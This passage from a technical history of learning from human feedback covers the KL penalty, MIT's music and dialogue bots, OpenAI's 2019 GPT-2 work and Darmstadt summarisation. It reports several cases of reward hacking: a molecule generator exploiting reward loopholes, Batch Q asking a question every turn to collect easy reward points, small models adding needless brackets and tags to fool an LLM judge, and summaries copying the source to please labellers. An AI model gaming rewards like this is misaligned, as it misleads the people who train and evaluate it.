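Here E_q is the average over the trained model's outputs. The first term favours outputs with high rewards, and the second favours outputs that were likely under the original model. The third favours variety, because it is largest for outputs the trained model is unlikely to produce. Multiplying the objective by c gives E_q[r(y)] − c × KL(q ‖ p), so c is the weight of the penalty.

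The best model under this objective has a simple form:

q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/c) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) exp(r(y)/c) over all outputs. To see why, take the logarithm of both sides and rearrange, which gives r(y)/c + log p(y) = log q*(y) + log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

L(q) = log Z − KL(q ‖ q*)

Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so L is highest when q equals q*.

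With rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 for the three replies and a penalty weight of 0.5, the multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e¹ = 2.72 and e² = 7.39. With a weight of 0.1 they are 1, 148 and 22,026. After rescaling, the probabilities are as follows:

| Reply | Reward | Starting probability | Best model, weight 0.5 | Best model, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0.70 | 0.448 | 0.003 |
| Less common | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.505 | 0.163 |
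| Rare | 1 | 0.01 | 0.047 | 0.834 |
| Average reward | | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.15 | 3.58 |

The formula is the same whether the reward model has scored the rare reply correctly or overrated it. If the reply really is the best one, the heavy penalty keeps the model from giving it more often. If the reward model has overrated it, the lighter penalty produces a model that makes the mistake five times out of six.

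Gibberish is much easier to exclude, because a long output's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. If the original model assigns each of 20 words a probability of one in 10,000, the whole string has a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰. A scaled reward of 20 multiplies that by about 500 million, which still leaves the string with practically no chance.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also concludes from the formula that if the starting model gives every output some probability, the best penalised model does too, so it cannot collapse onto a single output. This guarantee is weak in practice, since at a weight of 0.1 the reply that the starting model gave 70% of the time has almost disappeared.

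### Melodies and molecules

The KL penalty predates its use with language. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks already trained on data to generate sequences. They wanted to use rewards they did not fully trust to correct particular faults in a network's output while keeping what it had learned.

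Their first network learned to predict the next note of a melody from 30,000 songs. Its tunes lacked direction, and it often repeated one note too many times. The researchers wrote rewards based on a composition textbook, such as for staying in key and repeating short motifs, with a penalty of 100 points for each excessively repeated note. They kept a frozen copy of the network to supply its original note probabilities.

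They compared three algorithms. Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each possible next note, added log p to the reward but left out the −log q term. Ψ-learning and G-learning used the full penalty. Ψ-learning builds the starting probabilities into the values it learns, while G-learning keeps them separate and combines them with the learned values when it chooses a note. The table shows some of the results for 100,000 melodies from each model.

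| Measure | Original network | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessively repeated notes | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodic leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |

In 192 pairwise comparisons of melodies, listeners significantly preferred all three trained models to the original network, and preferred Q and Ψ to G. They had no clear preference between Q and Ψ, so the −log q term had no visible benefit here.

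The researchers also trained a network on the rules alone. By the end, its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the original network, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.026, the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible actions. The penalised models stayed closer to the original. This shows that the penalty preserved information from the songs, but the study doesn't show that it made the music more pleasant, because listeners never heard the rules-only model.

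In the second experiment, the model generated drug-like molecules, written as strings in which C stands for a carbon atom and N for a nitrogen atom. Training with Ψ-learning raised the share of valid strings from 30.3% to 35.8% and made the molecules easier to synthesise. But a general score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, because the model became more likely to generate simple molecules with a lot of carbon.

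The model also exploited loopholes in the reward. It could repeat "N" or write a long chain of carbon atoms that scored unrealistically high on one measure, so the researchers added more deductions by hand. A KL penalty does little to prevent the carbon chains because carbon was already very likely under the original network. It works best against exploits that the original network would almost never produce.

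### Learning from a log without trusting untried words

Another reason to keep the 2019 MIT chatbots close to their starting model was that they learned from a fixed log using Q-learning, which relies on the network's own estimate of the value of the best next word.

Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of the best next word. Suppose every word in the 20,000-word vocabulary is really worth 0.5 at some point in a reply, and the network's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.9. Q-learning uses it in the target for the preceding word, so the error spreads backwards through the reply.

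A system learning from a log can't correct such errors by trying the overrated words. The errors are also largest for words that the log rarely or never contains in that context, so the system learns to choose the words it has the least data on. Jaques and colleagues (2020) call this extrapolation error.

One of their remedies uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. The researchers ran the network that estimates future values five times, with different units off each time, and kept the lowest estimate for each word. If a familiar word's estimates range from 0.48 to 0.52, its value is 0.48. If an unfamiliar word's estimates range from 0.2 to 1.1, its value is 0.2, so it now ranks below the familiar word.

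The main remedy was the KL penalty. For each word a in context s, the researchers added log p(a | s) − log π(a | s) to the scaled reward, where π is the trained bot's policy. They called the whole approach Way Off-Policy learning, since the log came from bots very different from the one in training. Jaques and colleagues tested six versions:

- **Batch Q** is plain Q-learning from the log, with nothing to keep the network close to the chatbot it started from.
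- **Batch Q with dropout** adds the cautious estimates.
- **DBCQ** (discrete batch-constrained Q-learning) samples a few candidate words from the starting model and picks the one with the highest estimated value.
- **KL-control Q** adds the penalty to Q-learning.
- **KL-control Ψ** also replaces the maximum in the target with log Σ exp(Ψ(s′, a′)), a smooth version of the maximum that draws on the estimates for all the next words instead of only the highest. The researchers expected this to reduce overestimation.
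- **KL-control Ψ with model averaging** uses a weighted average of several of the logged chatbots as the starting model.

These are the crowd workers' average ratings:

| Version | Fluency | Diversity | Total (5–35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBCQ | 1.87 | 3.13 | 10.58 ± 1.55 |
| Batch Q | 2.36 | 2.20 | 11.91 ± 1.58 |
| Batch Q with dropout | 2.46 | 2.46 | 11.07 ± 1.82 |
| KL-control Q | 3.24 | 3.42 | 13.98 ± 1.81 |
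| KL-control Ψ | 3.73 | 2.82 | 14.67 ± 1.82 |
| KL-control Ψ, model averaging | 3.47 | 3.00 | 14.44 ± 1.96 |

The three versions with the penalty were significantly better than the three without it (F = 4.781, p < 0.05). The gap may be slightly larger than the table shows, because Batch Q's five published scores add up to 10.92, and the published total of 11.91 is probably a misprint. The differences among the penalised versions are too small to rank them. Dropout on its own made little difference.

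Batch Q learned to earn the easiest part of the reward, the points for question words and question marks. It asked a question every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The bots trained with a KL penalty also changed their style, but towards polite and cheerful sentences that a person might write.

The comparison with DBCQ is less convincing than it seems because the original method was designed for continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, and the MIT team had to leave out a component that they say may be essential. They say sampling from the starting model wasn't enough because the value network itself had drifted away from ordinary language. Its estimates for ordinary words were unreliable, so choosing the word with the highest estimate gave nearly random text, which explains DBCQ's high diversity and very low fluency. The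 KL penalty acts on the value network during training, so it prevents this drift instead of trying to correct for it afterwards.

With the larger log of 2020, the penalised bots again had the highest ratings of the trained bots, averaging 12.18 and 11.30, against 8.70 for Batch Q, 9.38 with dropout and 10.17 for DBCQ (F = 7.328, p < 0.005). This time the table also included the starting model, which scored 16.03. Users reacted more warmly to the penalised bots than to the starting model, but rated them clearly worse, especially for diversity (2.65 and 2.30, compared with 4.05). Jaques and colleagues found that all the trained bots repeated themselves more, and suspect that the bots settled on a narrow range of rewarded conversations because the log was so small. The penalty therefore prevented much of the damage that reinforcement learning would have done, but did not make the training worthwhile.

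### The same penalty at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2019 paper gives the reward for an output y to an input x as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π the model in training and ρ the starting model. Splitting the logarithm and dividing by β gives

R(x, y)/β = r(x, y)/β + log ρ(y | x) − log π(y | x)

With β written as c and ρ as p, these are the three terms of the MIT objective. Ziegler and colleagues say that they are following the music paper and the dialogue paper, so the line of descent is not in doubt. They also give the same formula for the best policy, ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), up to rescaling. The two systems differ in what surrounds the penalty:

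| | MIT dialogue system | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Formulas applied to the conversation | Reward model trained on people's choices |
| Algorithm | Q-learning | Policy gradient (PPO) |
| Text used for training | Fixed log from other chatbots | New samples from the model in training |
| Penalty weight | Fixed (c = 2) | Fixed or adaptive |
| Discount on later rewards | 0.5 per word | None |

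The penalty therefore had a somewhat different purpose in each system. At MIT it discouraged the bot from using words whose values it could not check against the log. OpenAI's model could get a score for any text it sampled, but the scores were reliable only for text like the samples people had judged, so the penalty helped keep the model close to such text. In the story-writing tasks the penalty was also part of the task, since labellers judged the style and OpenAI relied on the starting model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

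The adaptive weight was new. Training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. OpenAI therefore set a target for the KL divergence in some experiments and adjusted β after each batch:

e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β × (1 + 0.1e)

The clip function limits the relative error e to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 6 nats and the KL divergence reaches 9, the relative error is 0.5, which is clipped to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At 5.4 nats, β falls by 1%. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing. The summarisation runs used fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.03.

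In another test at OpenAI, the researchers replaced the penalty with a reward for variety, which amounts to keeping −log π and dropping log ρ. The model still wrote gibberish, though it was more varied. The music model had succeeded with log p and no variety term, so together the two results suggest that the link to the starting model is mainly what prevents gibberish.

The KL penalty keeps text fluent but doesn't ensure that its content is good. A coding error at OpenAI once reversed the reward while the model was still pulled towards natural language. Because labellers had given sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to produce only fluent, sexually explicit text.

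### Is the penalty still needed?

The penalty is still usually used in training on human preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives almost the same objective as the 2019 work, with the reward model's score added at the end of an answer and the penalty applied across its tokens. Many developers of reasoning models, however, have dropped the penalty since 2025. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the projects that trained without it, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those that kept it and also did well.

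These models mostly learn from mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check, so they have less opportunity to exploit the reward. They may also need to move a long way from where they started. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes how even a small penalty pulled the model back almost to its starting point in the second stage of training. Its results on competition mathematics then stopped improving, and the developers set the penalty's weight to zero. The penalty made little difference in two other papers. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small model trained with GRPO averaged 53.4% on mathematics tests with the penalty and 54.0% without it, and *iGRPO* (2026) reports only marginal gains from keeping it.

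Dropping the KL penalty has worked less well outside mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes training a model to assign billing codes to hospital cases. Removing the penalty often made training collapse, though the runs that did not collapse did better than runs with the penalty. *APO* (2025), on models that handle images as well as text, found that reasoning improved faster without the penalty but that general abilities were better preserved with it.

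*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) showed that how developers apply the penalty also matters. OpenAI's 2019 method subtracts the log-ratio of the sampled text from the reward, which on average changes the weights in the right direction. Differentiating the same log-ratio as part of the training loss adds only noise, because its average effect on the weights is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a constant baseline from the reward leaves the average update unchanged. GRPO usually puts a less noisy estimate of the divergence in the loss, which pushes the weights in a somewhat wrong direction.

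Shah and colleagues tested four combinations, and only the 2019 one had a correct average gradient. It gave better results on mathematics and on science questions that the models had not trained for. Skywork's test used the GRPO form, so it is weaker evidence against the original penalty than it first appears. Shah and colleagues also found that a penalty can stabilise training when the model learns from text from an older version of itself, which is the modern situation closest to learning from MIT's log.

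Another criticism concerns the direction of the divergence. KL(q ‖ p) averages over what the trained model writes, so it rises little when that model stops doing things the starting model could do. In the three-reply example, a model that always gives the common reply has a divergence of only 0.36 nats. The reverse, KL(p ‖ q), would be infinite, because the trained model never gives two replies that the starting model sometimes gave. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models lose variety in their solutions and forget earlier skills whether they are trained with the usual penalty or with none, and that the reverse form better preserves both variety and skills. *ARMOR* (2026) found that the usual penalty could not provide both stability and steady improvement.

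The most direct test of the penalty with different kinds of reward is in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), which compares small models trained with no penalty, with a KL penalty and with the paper's own method, gradient regularisation. The figures show the percentage of comparisons won against a reference answer for instruction following, and the percentage of correct answers for school mathematics. B stands for billion parameters.

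| Task and source of reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, language model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, language model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
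| Mathematics, automatic check | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The KL penalty helped whenever the reward came from a model that could be wrong, and was useless or harmful when a program checked the answers. Without a penalty, the 1.5B model fell from 37.5% to 1.9% in mathematics when a language model judged its answers. Models in these experiments learned to get high scores from the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags. Reward models trained on human judgements can also be wrong, so this evidence supports keeping some safeguard in RLHF, although the preferences in this experiment came from GPT-4.1 Nano rather than people.

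But a KL penalty doesn't correct a faulty reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage by limiting how far the model can move. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) says the penalty keeps exploits rare only if the starting model seldom produces them and the permitted divergence is small. In the three-reply example, the starting model seldom produces the exploit, but a penalty weight of 0.1 doesn't keep the divergence small.

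Gradient regularisation penalises the squared length of the reward's gradient and puts no limit on the distance from the starting model. The penalty steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change to the model would lower its reward a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that such peaks are often errors in the reward, since two nearly identical answers seldom differ greatly in quality. Gradient regularisation outperformed the KL penalty in every row of the table. It would not help if a reward were wrong over a broad, flat region, and they warn that it could then even encourage the model to exploit the error, though they did not see this in their experiments.

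## OpenAI's 2019 experiment compared with the earlier work

In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues combined the KL penalty with other components in a single training procedure. They started with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from a broad collection of web pages.

OpenAI applied the procedure to four tasks. In two of them, GPT-2 continued passages from novels, cheerfully in one and with vivid physical description in the other. In the remaining two, it summarised news articles and Reddit posts respectively. Each task had its own labels and tuned model.

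### One choice among four outputs

Labellers from Scale AI saw four outputs for each input and picked the best. Reading a long article takes much of a labeller's time, so it makes sense to have them judge four summaries of it instead of two. Each choice also gives three pairwise comparisons, because the labeller preferred the chosen output to each of the other three.

The reward model began as a copy of GPT-2. The researchers replaced its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a new layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for input x and output y. If the labeller picks output y_b, the loss is

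loss = −log [ exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ)) ]

With two outputs instead of four, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. If the reward model gives the four outputs rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, it predicts a 46% chance that the labeller will pick the first and a 10% chance that they will pick the last. The loss is 0.79 if they pick the first and 2.29 if they pick the last.

The researchers then trained the language model with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the model. The model wrote two million outputs, and the reward for each was the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. People had made 5,000 choices, so there were 400 scored outputs per human choice.

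In some runs, labellers judged only the outputs of the original model, before reinforcement learning began. In others, they also judged new outputs while training went on, because a reward model may score badly when the text no longer resembles what it learned from. Before the model wrote the n-th of its N outputs, the researchers wanted to have this many labels:

labels(n) = L₀ + (L − L₀) × [1 − (1 − n/N)²]

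L₀ is the number of labels at the start and L is the number at the end. Labellers had to supply three-quarters of the additional labels by halfway through training, and training paused if they fell behind. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, starting from GPT-2 each time.

### Cheerful and descriptive writing

Like the translation researchers, the OpenAI team began with a simulated rater. They trained a classifier to recognise positive Amazon reviews and used it instead of a person to choose between continuations. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, a small version of GPT-2 learned nearly as well as when it was trained directly on the classifier's score.

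The next experiment used human labellers instead. The table shows how often they preferred a model tuned on 5,000 human choices to each alternative. All of those choices were collected before reinforcement learning began. Three labellers voted on each of 1,024 passages, and the majority decided the result.

| Alternative | Cheerful | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88% | 86% |
| Model trained on the review classifier | 77% | – |
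| Model tuned on 20,000 choices | 48% | 47% |
| Model tuned on 5,000 choices, some of them fresh | 50% | 48% |

Five thousand choices were enough, and more or newer labels made little difference. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks needed little data because a language model trained on general text can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples.

The 77% result matters most for the comparison with translation. In the 2018 Heidelberg study, a reward model trained on students' ratings did no better than one trained on BLEU scores. In OpenAI's experiment, people clearly preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained on an automatic substitute. But the substitute was a classifier of product reviews, which was easy to beat because it is poorly suited to evaluating fiction.

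The evaluators came from the same pool as the people who supplied the training labels. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous", because a model can learn the labellers' habits without learning what the researchers wanted. The risk was small for cheerful text, since readers' opinions more or less define what counts as cheerful, but much greater for summaries.

### Summaries that copied the source

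To get a summary from GPT-2, the researchers added "TL;DR:" after the article or post, an internet abbreviation for "too long; didn't read". They tuned the main models on 60,000 choices, with fresh labels throughout. This is how often labellers preferred their summaries to the alternatives:

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
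| The same, then tuned on 60,000 choices | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-2 tuned on 60,000 choices, none of them fresh | 64% | 65% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

Evaluators preferred the summaries by OpenAI's 2019 model to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they preferred the post's first three sentences to the model's summaries. This suggests that the model had probably not learned to summarise very well. The researchers found that 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries were copied whole from the source, although nothing in the model's design required copying.

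The fine-tuned model copied selectively. On Reddit, 28.3% of its summaries began with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a greeting or a filler word such as "hi" or "so". The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the fine-tuned model may not have learned this from the human labels.

The advantage of copying was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each data set and found that the tuned model made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for the model trained on human-written summaries. That model paraphrased more, but it made false statements by swapping names and combining sentences.

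Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none against copying, and since copying is the easiest way to be accurate, training may have reinforced copying. But that does not explain why labellers also preferred the opening sentences to human-written summaries, 97% of the time on Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked mainly for copied text, which is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate.

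This failure differs from the one at eBay, where customers' star ratings contained almost nothing a model could learn. The summary labels had a clear pattern, but it was not quite the one the researchers wanted. Agreement measures such as those in the Heidelberg study would not detect this mismatch, because labellers who share a shortcut agree with each other. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not have fixed it either.

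The effect of extra labels was unclear. On Reddit, the model tuned on 60,000 choices beat the one tuned on 15,000 in 79% of comparisons but beat the one tuned on 30,000 in only 40%. On news, the figures were 47% and 62%. Results varied a lot between training runs, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the runs with human labels, so the apparent benefit of fresh labels is also uncertain.

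### Ratings that drifted and labels that arrived too fast

The Heidelberg group had preferred star ratings to comparisons, and an appendix to the OpenAI paper helps explain why OpenAI did not. An earlier version of OpenAI's system had asked labellers for scores from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, so the researchers had to adjust the scores, much as the Heidelberg group had standardised its students' ratings. If many scores clustered on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a careless labeller could pass the quality checks by, for example, always giving one of them. As the model improved, labellers also got used to better text and their standards shifted.

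The last problem arises only when labelling continues during training. The Heidelberg students rated a fixed set of translations, so they had no improving system to adjust to. The groups therefore disagree about star ratings and comparisons partly because they collected their data differently.

Continuous labelling caused other difficulties. A fault in the labelling, the reward model or the reinforcement learning stopped all three. Scale AI also had to return labels so fast that some poor ones entered training before it identified the labellers responsible. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that working in batches would be better. They would collect labels, train the reward model and the language model, then collect labels on the new language model's outputs. They note that Li and colleagues at Facebook had reached a similar conclusion in 2016 with their question-answering bot.

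### Ten preferences from one reader

More than a year before the OpenAI paper, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt had learned a reward from preferences between texts and used it for reinforcement learning. In *APRIL*, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) aimed to reduce the hundreds of thousands of judgements that Heidelberg's pairwise method required. In their view, the method wasted judgements because it mostly showed users one good output and one bad one, which does little to separate the best outputs from the good ones, and because it used each answer for only one update.

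Their system builds a 100-word summary of several news articles by selecting sentences from them. It begins by assembling thousands of candidate summaries at random, and then it

1. shows the reader two candidates and asks which is better;
2. updates a simple Bradley–Terry model that ranks all the candidates;
3. picks the next pair, favouring summaries whose quality it is least sure of;
4. after the last answer, uses reinforcement learning to build a new summary sentence by sentence.

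The reward for a summary is the share of candidates that it ranks above in the learned ranking. A summary that ranks above 9,000 of 10,000 candidates earns 0.9. The system can compute this reward any number of times, so reinforcement learning can run for 5,000 rounds on ten human answers.

With simulated users, the new method matched or beat Heidelberg's method using ten answers instead of 100. Seven people then compared the two methods' summaries on three topics, and all of them preferred the new method's summary every time. A simulated user who never made a mistake had supplied the preferences used to produce these summaries.

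Ten answers were enough only because the system combined the learned ranking with a hand-written rule for scoring summaries, and with ten answers the rule had the larger weight. When Gao and colleagues used the learned ranking alone, none of the methods they tested for choosing pairs beat the rule by itself. The rule provided prior knowledge, as GPT-2 did in OpenAI's experiment.

The follow-up study used real preferences. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019), in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, first asked 12 people to compare pairs of summaries. A comparison took 43 seconds on average, while marking the important phrases in a single summary took 102. People were also more reliable when the summaries differed more in quality. The researchers modelled this with a logistic curve:

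P(prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp((U_B − U_A)/m))

U is a summary's quality score from 0 to 10, calculated from its overlap with human-written summaries. The value of m that best fitted the answers was 2.14. When two summaries are about one point apart, the formula predicts that 62% of people will pick the higher-scoring one, and 7 of the 12 did. When they are about five points apart, it predicts 91%, and all 12 did.

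Seven people then gave the system ten preferences on each of three topics and compared the resulting summaries with ones made without their preferences. They chose the summary based on their preferences in 15 of 21 cases. Choosing at random would produce 15 or more about 4% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

Gao and colleagues argued that a single general model "hardly fits anyone's needs perfectly", because what counts as important in a summary depends on the reader. Someone who knows little about the Kennedy assassination needs different facts from someone who has studied it for years. Their system therefore learned a reward from scratch for each reader and topic.

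### Learned rewards for news and conversation

The closest parallel to OpenAI's summarisation work, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), appeared in the same month and used ratings that other researchers had already published. For each of 500 news articles, crowd workers had rated one summary written by a person and four written by machines. Each of the 2,500 summaries had five ratings, for a total of 12,500.

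The usual reward for training summarisers was ROUGE, which counts how many of the reference summary's word sequences also occur in the output. Böhm and colleagues found that ROUGE was a poor guide to the quality of individual summaries. Its correlation with the human ratings was below 0.3, and the raters judged fewer than half of the summaries with good ROUGE scores to be good.

Their best reward model reached a correlation of 0.505 without using a reference summary. It passed the article and the summary through BERT, a language model Google had trained on general text, and a small network turned BERT's output into a score. The researchers tried training it either by regression on the ratings or with a Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons derived from the ratings. Training on comparisons gave a higher correlation in all six neural designs they tried, though often only slightly (0.505 against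 0.487 for the best design).

That is the opposite of the Heidelberg result. Five summaries of an article make ten pairs, so 500 articles gave up to 5,000 pairs, while Heidelberg had 400. Like Tan and Monz's later results, this suggests that the main problem with Heidelberg's pairwise reward model was too little data.

The researchers then used the reward to train two summarisers, one of which built its summaries entirely from sentences in the article. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two existing systems. But this summariser also received a hand-set bonus for choosing any of the first three sentences, so its higher rating can't be attributed to the learned reward alone.

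The second test is fairer. It used an existing system that selected sentences and passed them to a separate network for rewriting, and the researchers mainly changed the reward for the selection. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles. The version trained on the learned reward averaged 2.20, compared with 1.75 for the version trained on ROUGE, and was rated higher for 75% of the articles. The evaluation was small, but the difference was significant, and it shows that training on a reward learned from people could produce summaries that people liked better.

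Neither earlier summariser used a KL penalty or had much need for one, because reinforcement learning only chose among sentences that a journalist had written, so the output could not drift into gibberish. OpenAI's model could write anything, but it ended up copying almost everything in its news summaries. The Darmstadt sentence selector scored higher on ROUGE than OpenAI's model for the same collection of news articles (39.6 against 37.4 for single words). But nobody compared the two systems' summaries directly, and neither team was trying to maximise ROUGE.

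In *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019) trained models to evaluate conversations and fed the models' outputs into a response generator in two ways. Both significantly improved the responses in human and automatic evaluations. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the rewards were learned from people but smoothed to allow supervised learning. The method therefore used a learned reward, as RLHF does, but not reinforcement learning.

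### Four systems side by side

| | Heidelberg, 2018 | MIT, 2019 | Darmstadt, 2019 | OpenAI, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Translation | Open conversation | News summaries | Two writing styles, two kinds of summary |
| Starting model | Translator trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs | Chatbot trained on films and Reddit | Sentence selectors, one with a trained rewriting network | GPT-2, 774 million parameters |
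| Human judgement | Up to 16,000 star ratings of 800 translations, or up to 7,000 choices between pairs | Users' reactions in 14,232 exchanges | 12,500 existing ratings of 2,500 summaries | 5,000 choices among four for style, 60,000 for summaries |
| Reward model | New network, also trained on 90,000 BLEU scores | None for most rewards; formulas applied to the text | Small network on top of a frozen BERT | Copy of GPT-2, trained further |
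| Learning algorithm | REINFORCE | Q-learning and Ψ-learning from a log | Temporal-difference learning and actor-critic | PPO |
| KL penalty | No; cautious sampling | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fresh labels during training | No | No | No | In some runs |
| Human evaluation of the result | None | 718 ratings | 30 articles with five raters, 20 with three | 1,024 inputs per comparison, three labellers each |

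Three of the four systems, including OpenAI's, trained a reward model on explicit human judgements and then used that model in reinforcement learning. Of these three, only OpenAI's also had a KL penalty. The fourth system, from MIT, had a KL penalty but lacked a reward model of the usual kind.

The human evaluations differ as much as the methods. OpenAI and Darmstadt showed that people preferred the trained system's output to the output of an untuned or differently trained system. Jaques and colleagues found no improvement over their starting model in quality ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues measured their gain of 1.1 BLEU points only with automatic scores, so we don't know whether readers would notice it.

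### What the papers cite

OpenAI and the translation researchers borrowed from each other. Kreutzer and colleagues took the Bradley–Terry reward model from OpenAI and DeepMind's work on games and robots, introducing their pairwise loss with the words "Following Christiano et al. (2017)". They note that their own ratings came from a fixed log, while Christiano and colleagues kept asking people for new ones.

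Jaques and colleagues cite the same 2017 paper, but as an example of what to avoid, because they argue that having people press a button to show their preferences does not scale. They don't cite the Heidelberg rating study, although it had appeared a year earlier and dealt with learning from human feedback on text.

At Darmstadt, Gao and colleagues built directly on the Heidelberg group's pairwise method and cited Christiano and colleagues' paper on games and robots as a related use of preferences. Böhm and colleagues, also at Darmstadt, took the term "bandit feedback" from the Heidelberg group but do not cite Christiano's paper. Gao worked on both Darmstadt projects, so Böhm and colleagues probably took their version of the Bradley–Terry loss from the Darmstadt group's earlier research.

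OpenAI's paper cites all these groups. It credits Christiano and colleagues for the choices between outputs and Jaques and colleagues for the KL penalty. The Heidelberg rating study, the Darmstadt summarisation tool and the work of Yi and colleagues appear only in its survey of related research. OpenAI's researchers evidently knew of this work, but citing it there is no evidence that it shaped their design. They describe the study by Böhm and colleagues as concurrent and say it examined the learned reward for news summaries in more detail than they did.

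Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the 2017 and 2019 papers. OpenAI could therefore draw on its own earlier work for reward models trained on comparisons and did not need to learn of them from translation research.

### Why the academic methods stayed specialised

One possible explanation is that academic researchers had narrower goals. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviews 95 papers on human feedback in language models. Of these, 22 date from 2014 to 2019 and used older kinds of model, including the Heidelberg and MIT systems. The goal in most of the 22 was to produce translations or conversations that people would prefer, and in none was it to align a model with human values. Few used direct human feedback.

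Kirk and colleagues place OpenAI's 2019 paper, like the earlier academic work, among those with practical aims. OpenAI's labellers judged how cheerful or descriptive a text was and how good summaries were. OpenAI also tuned a separate model for each task, so each model was no more general in use than a translation system.

Unlike the earlier researchers, Ziegler and colleagues had the longer-term aim of working towards methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Such methods depend on training with natural language, which helps to explain why OpenAI looked for one procedure that it could try on several tasks. Gao and colleagues objected on principle to a single model for everyone, while Böhm and colleagues thought it acceptable to design a reward for just one task. The difference in purpose does not explain why OpenAI's procedure worked as well as it did on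 style.

A shortage of human judgements is a weaker explanation than it first seems, because the Heidelberg students may have given 16,000 star ratings, about three times the number of choices that OpenAI needed for a style task. The big difference is that OpenAI's judgements covered far more texts. Up to 16 students rated each of 800 translations, whereas most of OpenAI's 5,000 choices were between four new continuations, so its reward model learned from at least 16,000 texts. Repeated ratings make the score for each text more reliable, but they don't give a reward model more texts to learn from. The Heidelberg group had good reason to put reliability first after its experience with eBay's customers, but this may have limited how many texts it covered.

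In the Darmstadt experiments, the benefit of a pre-trained model depended on the rest of the system. With the same ratings and loss, replacing ordinary word vectors with BERT raised the reward model's correlation with human judgement from 0.354 to 0.505. But in another design, which compared sentences one by one, BERT did worse than a simpler encoder.

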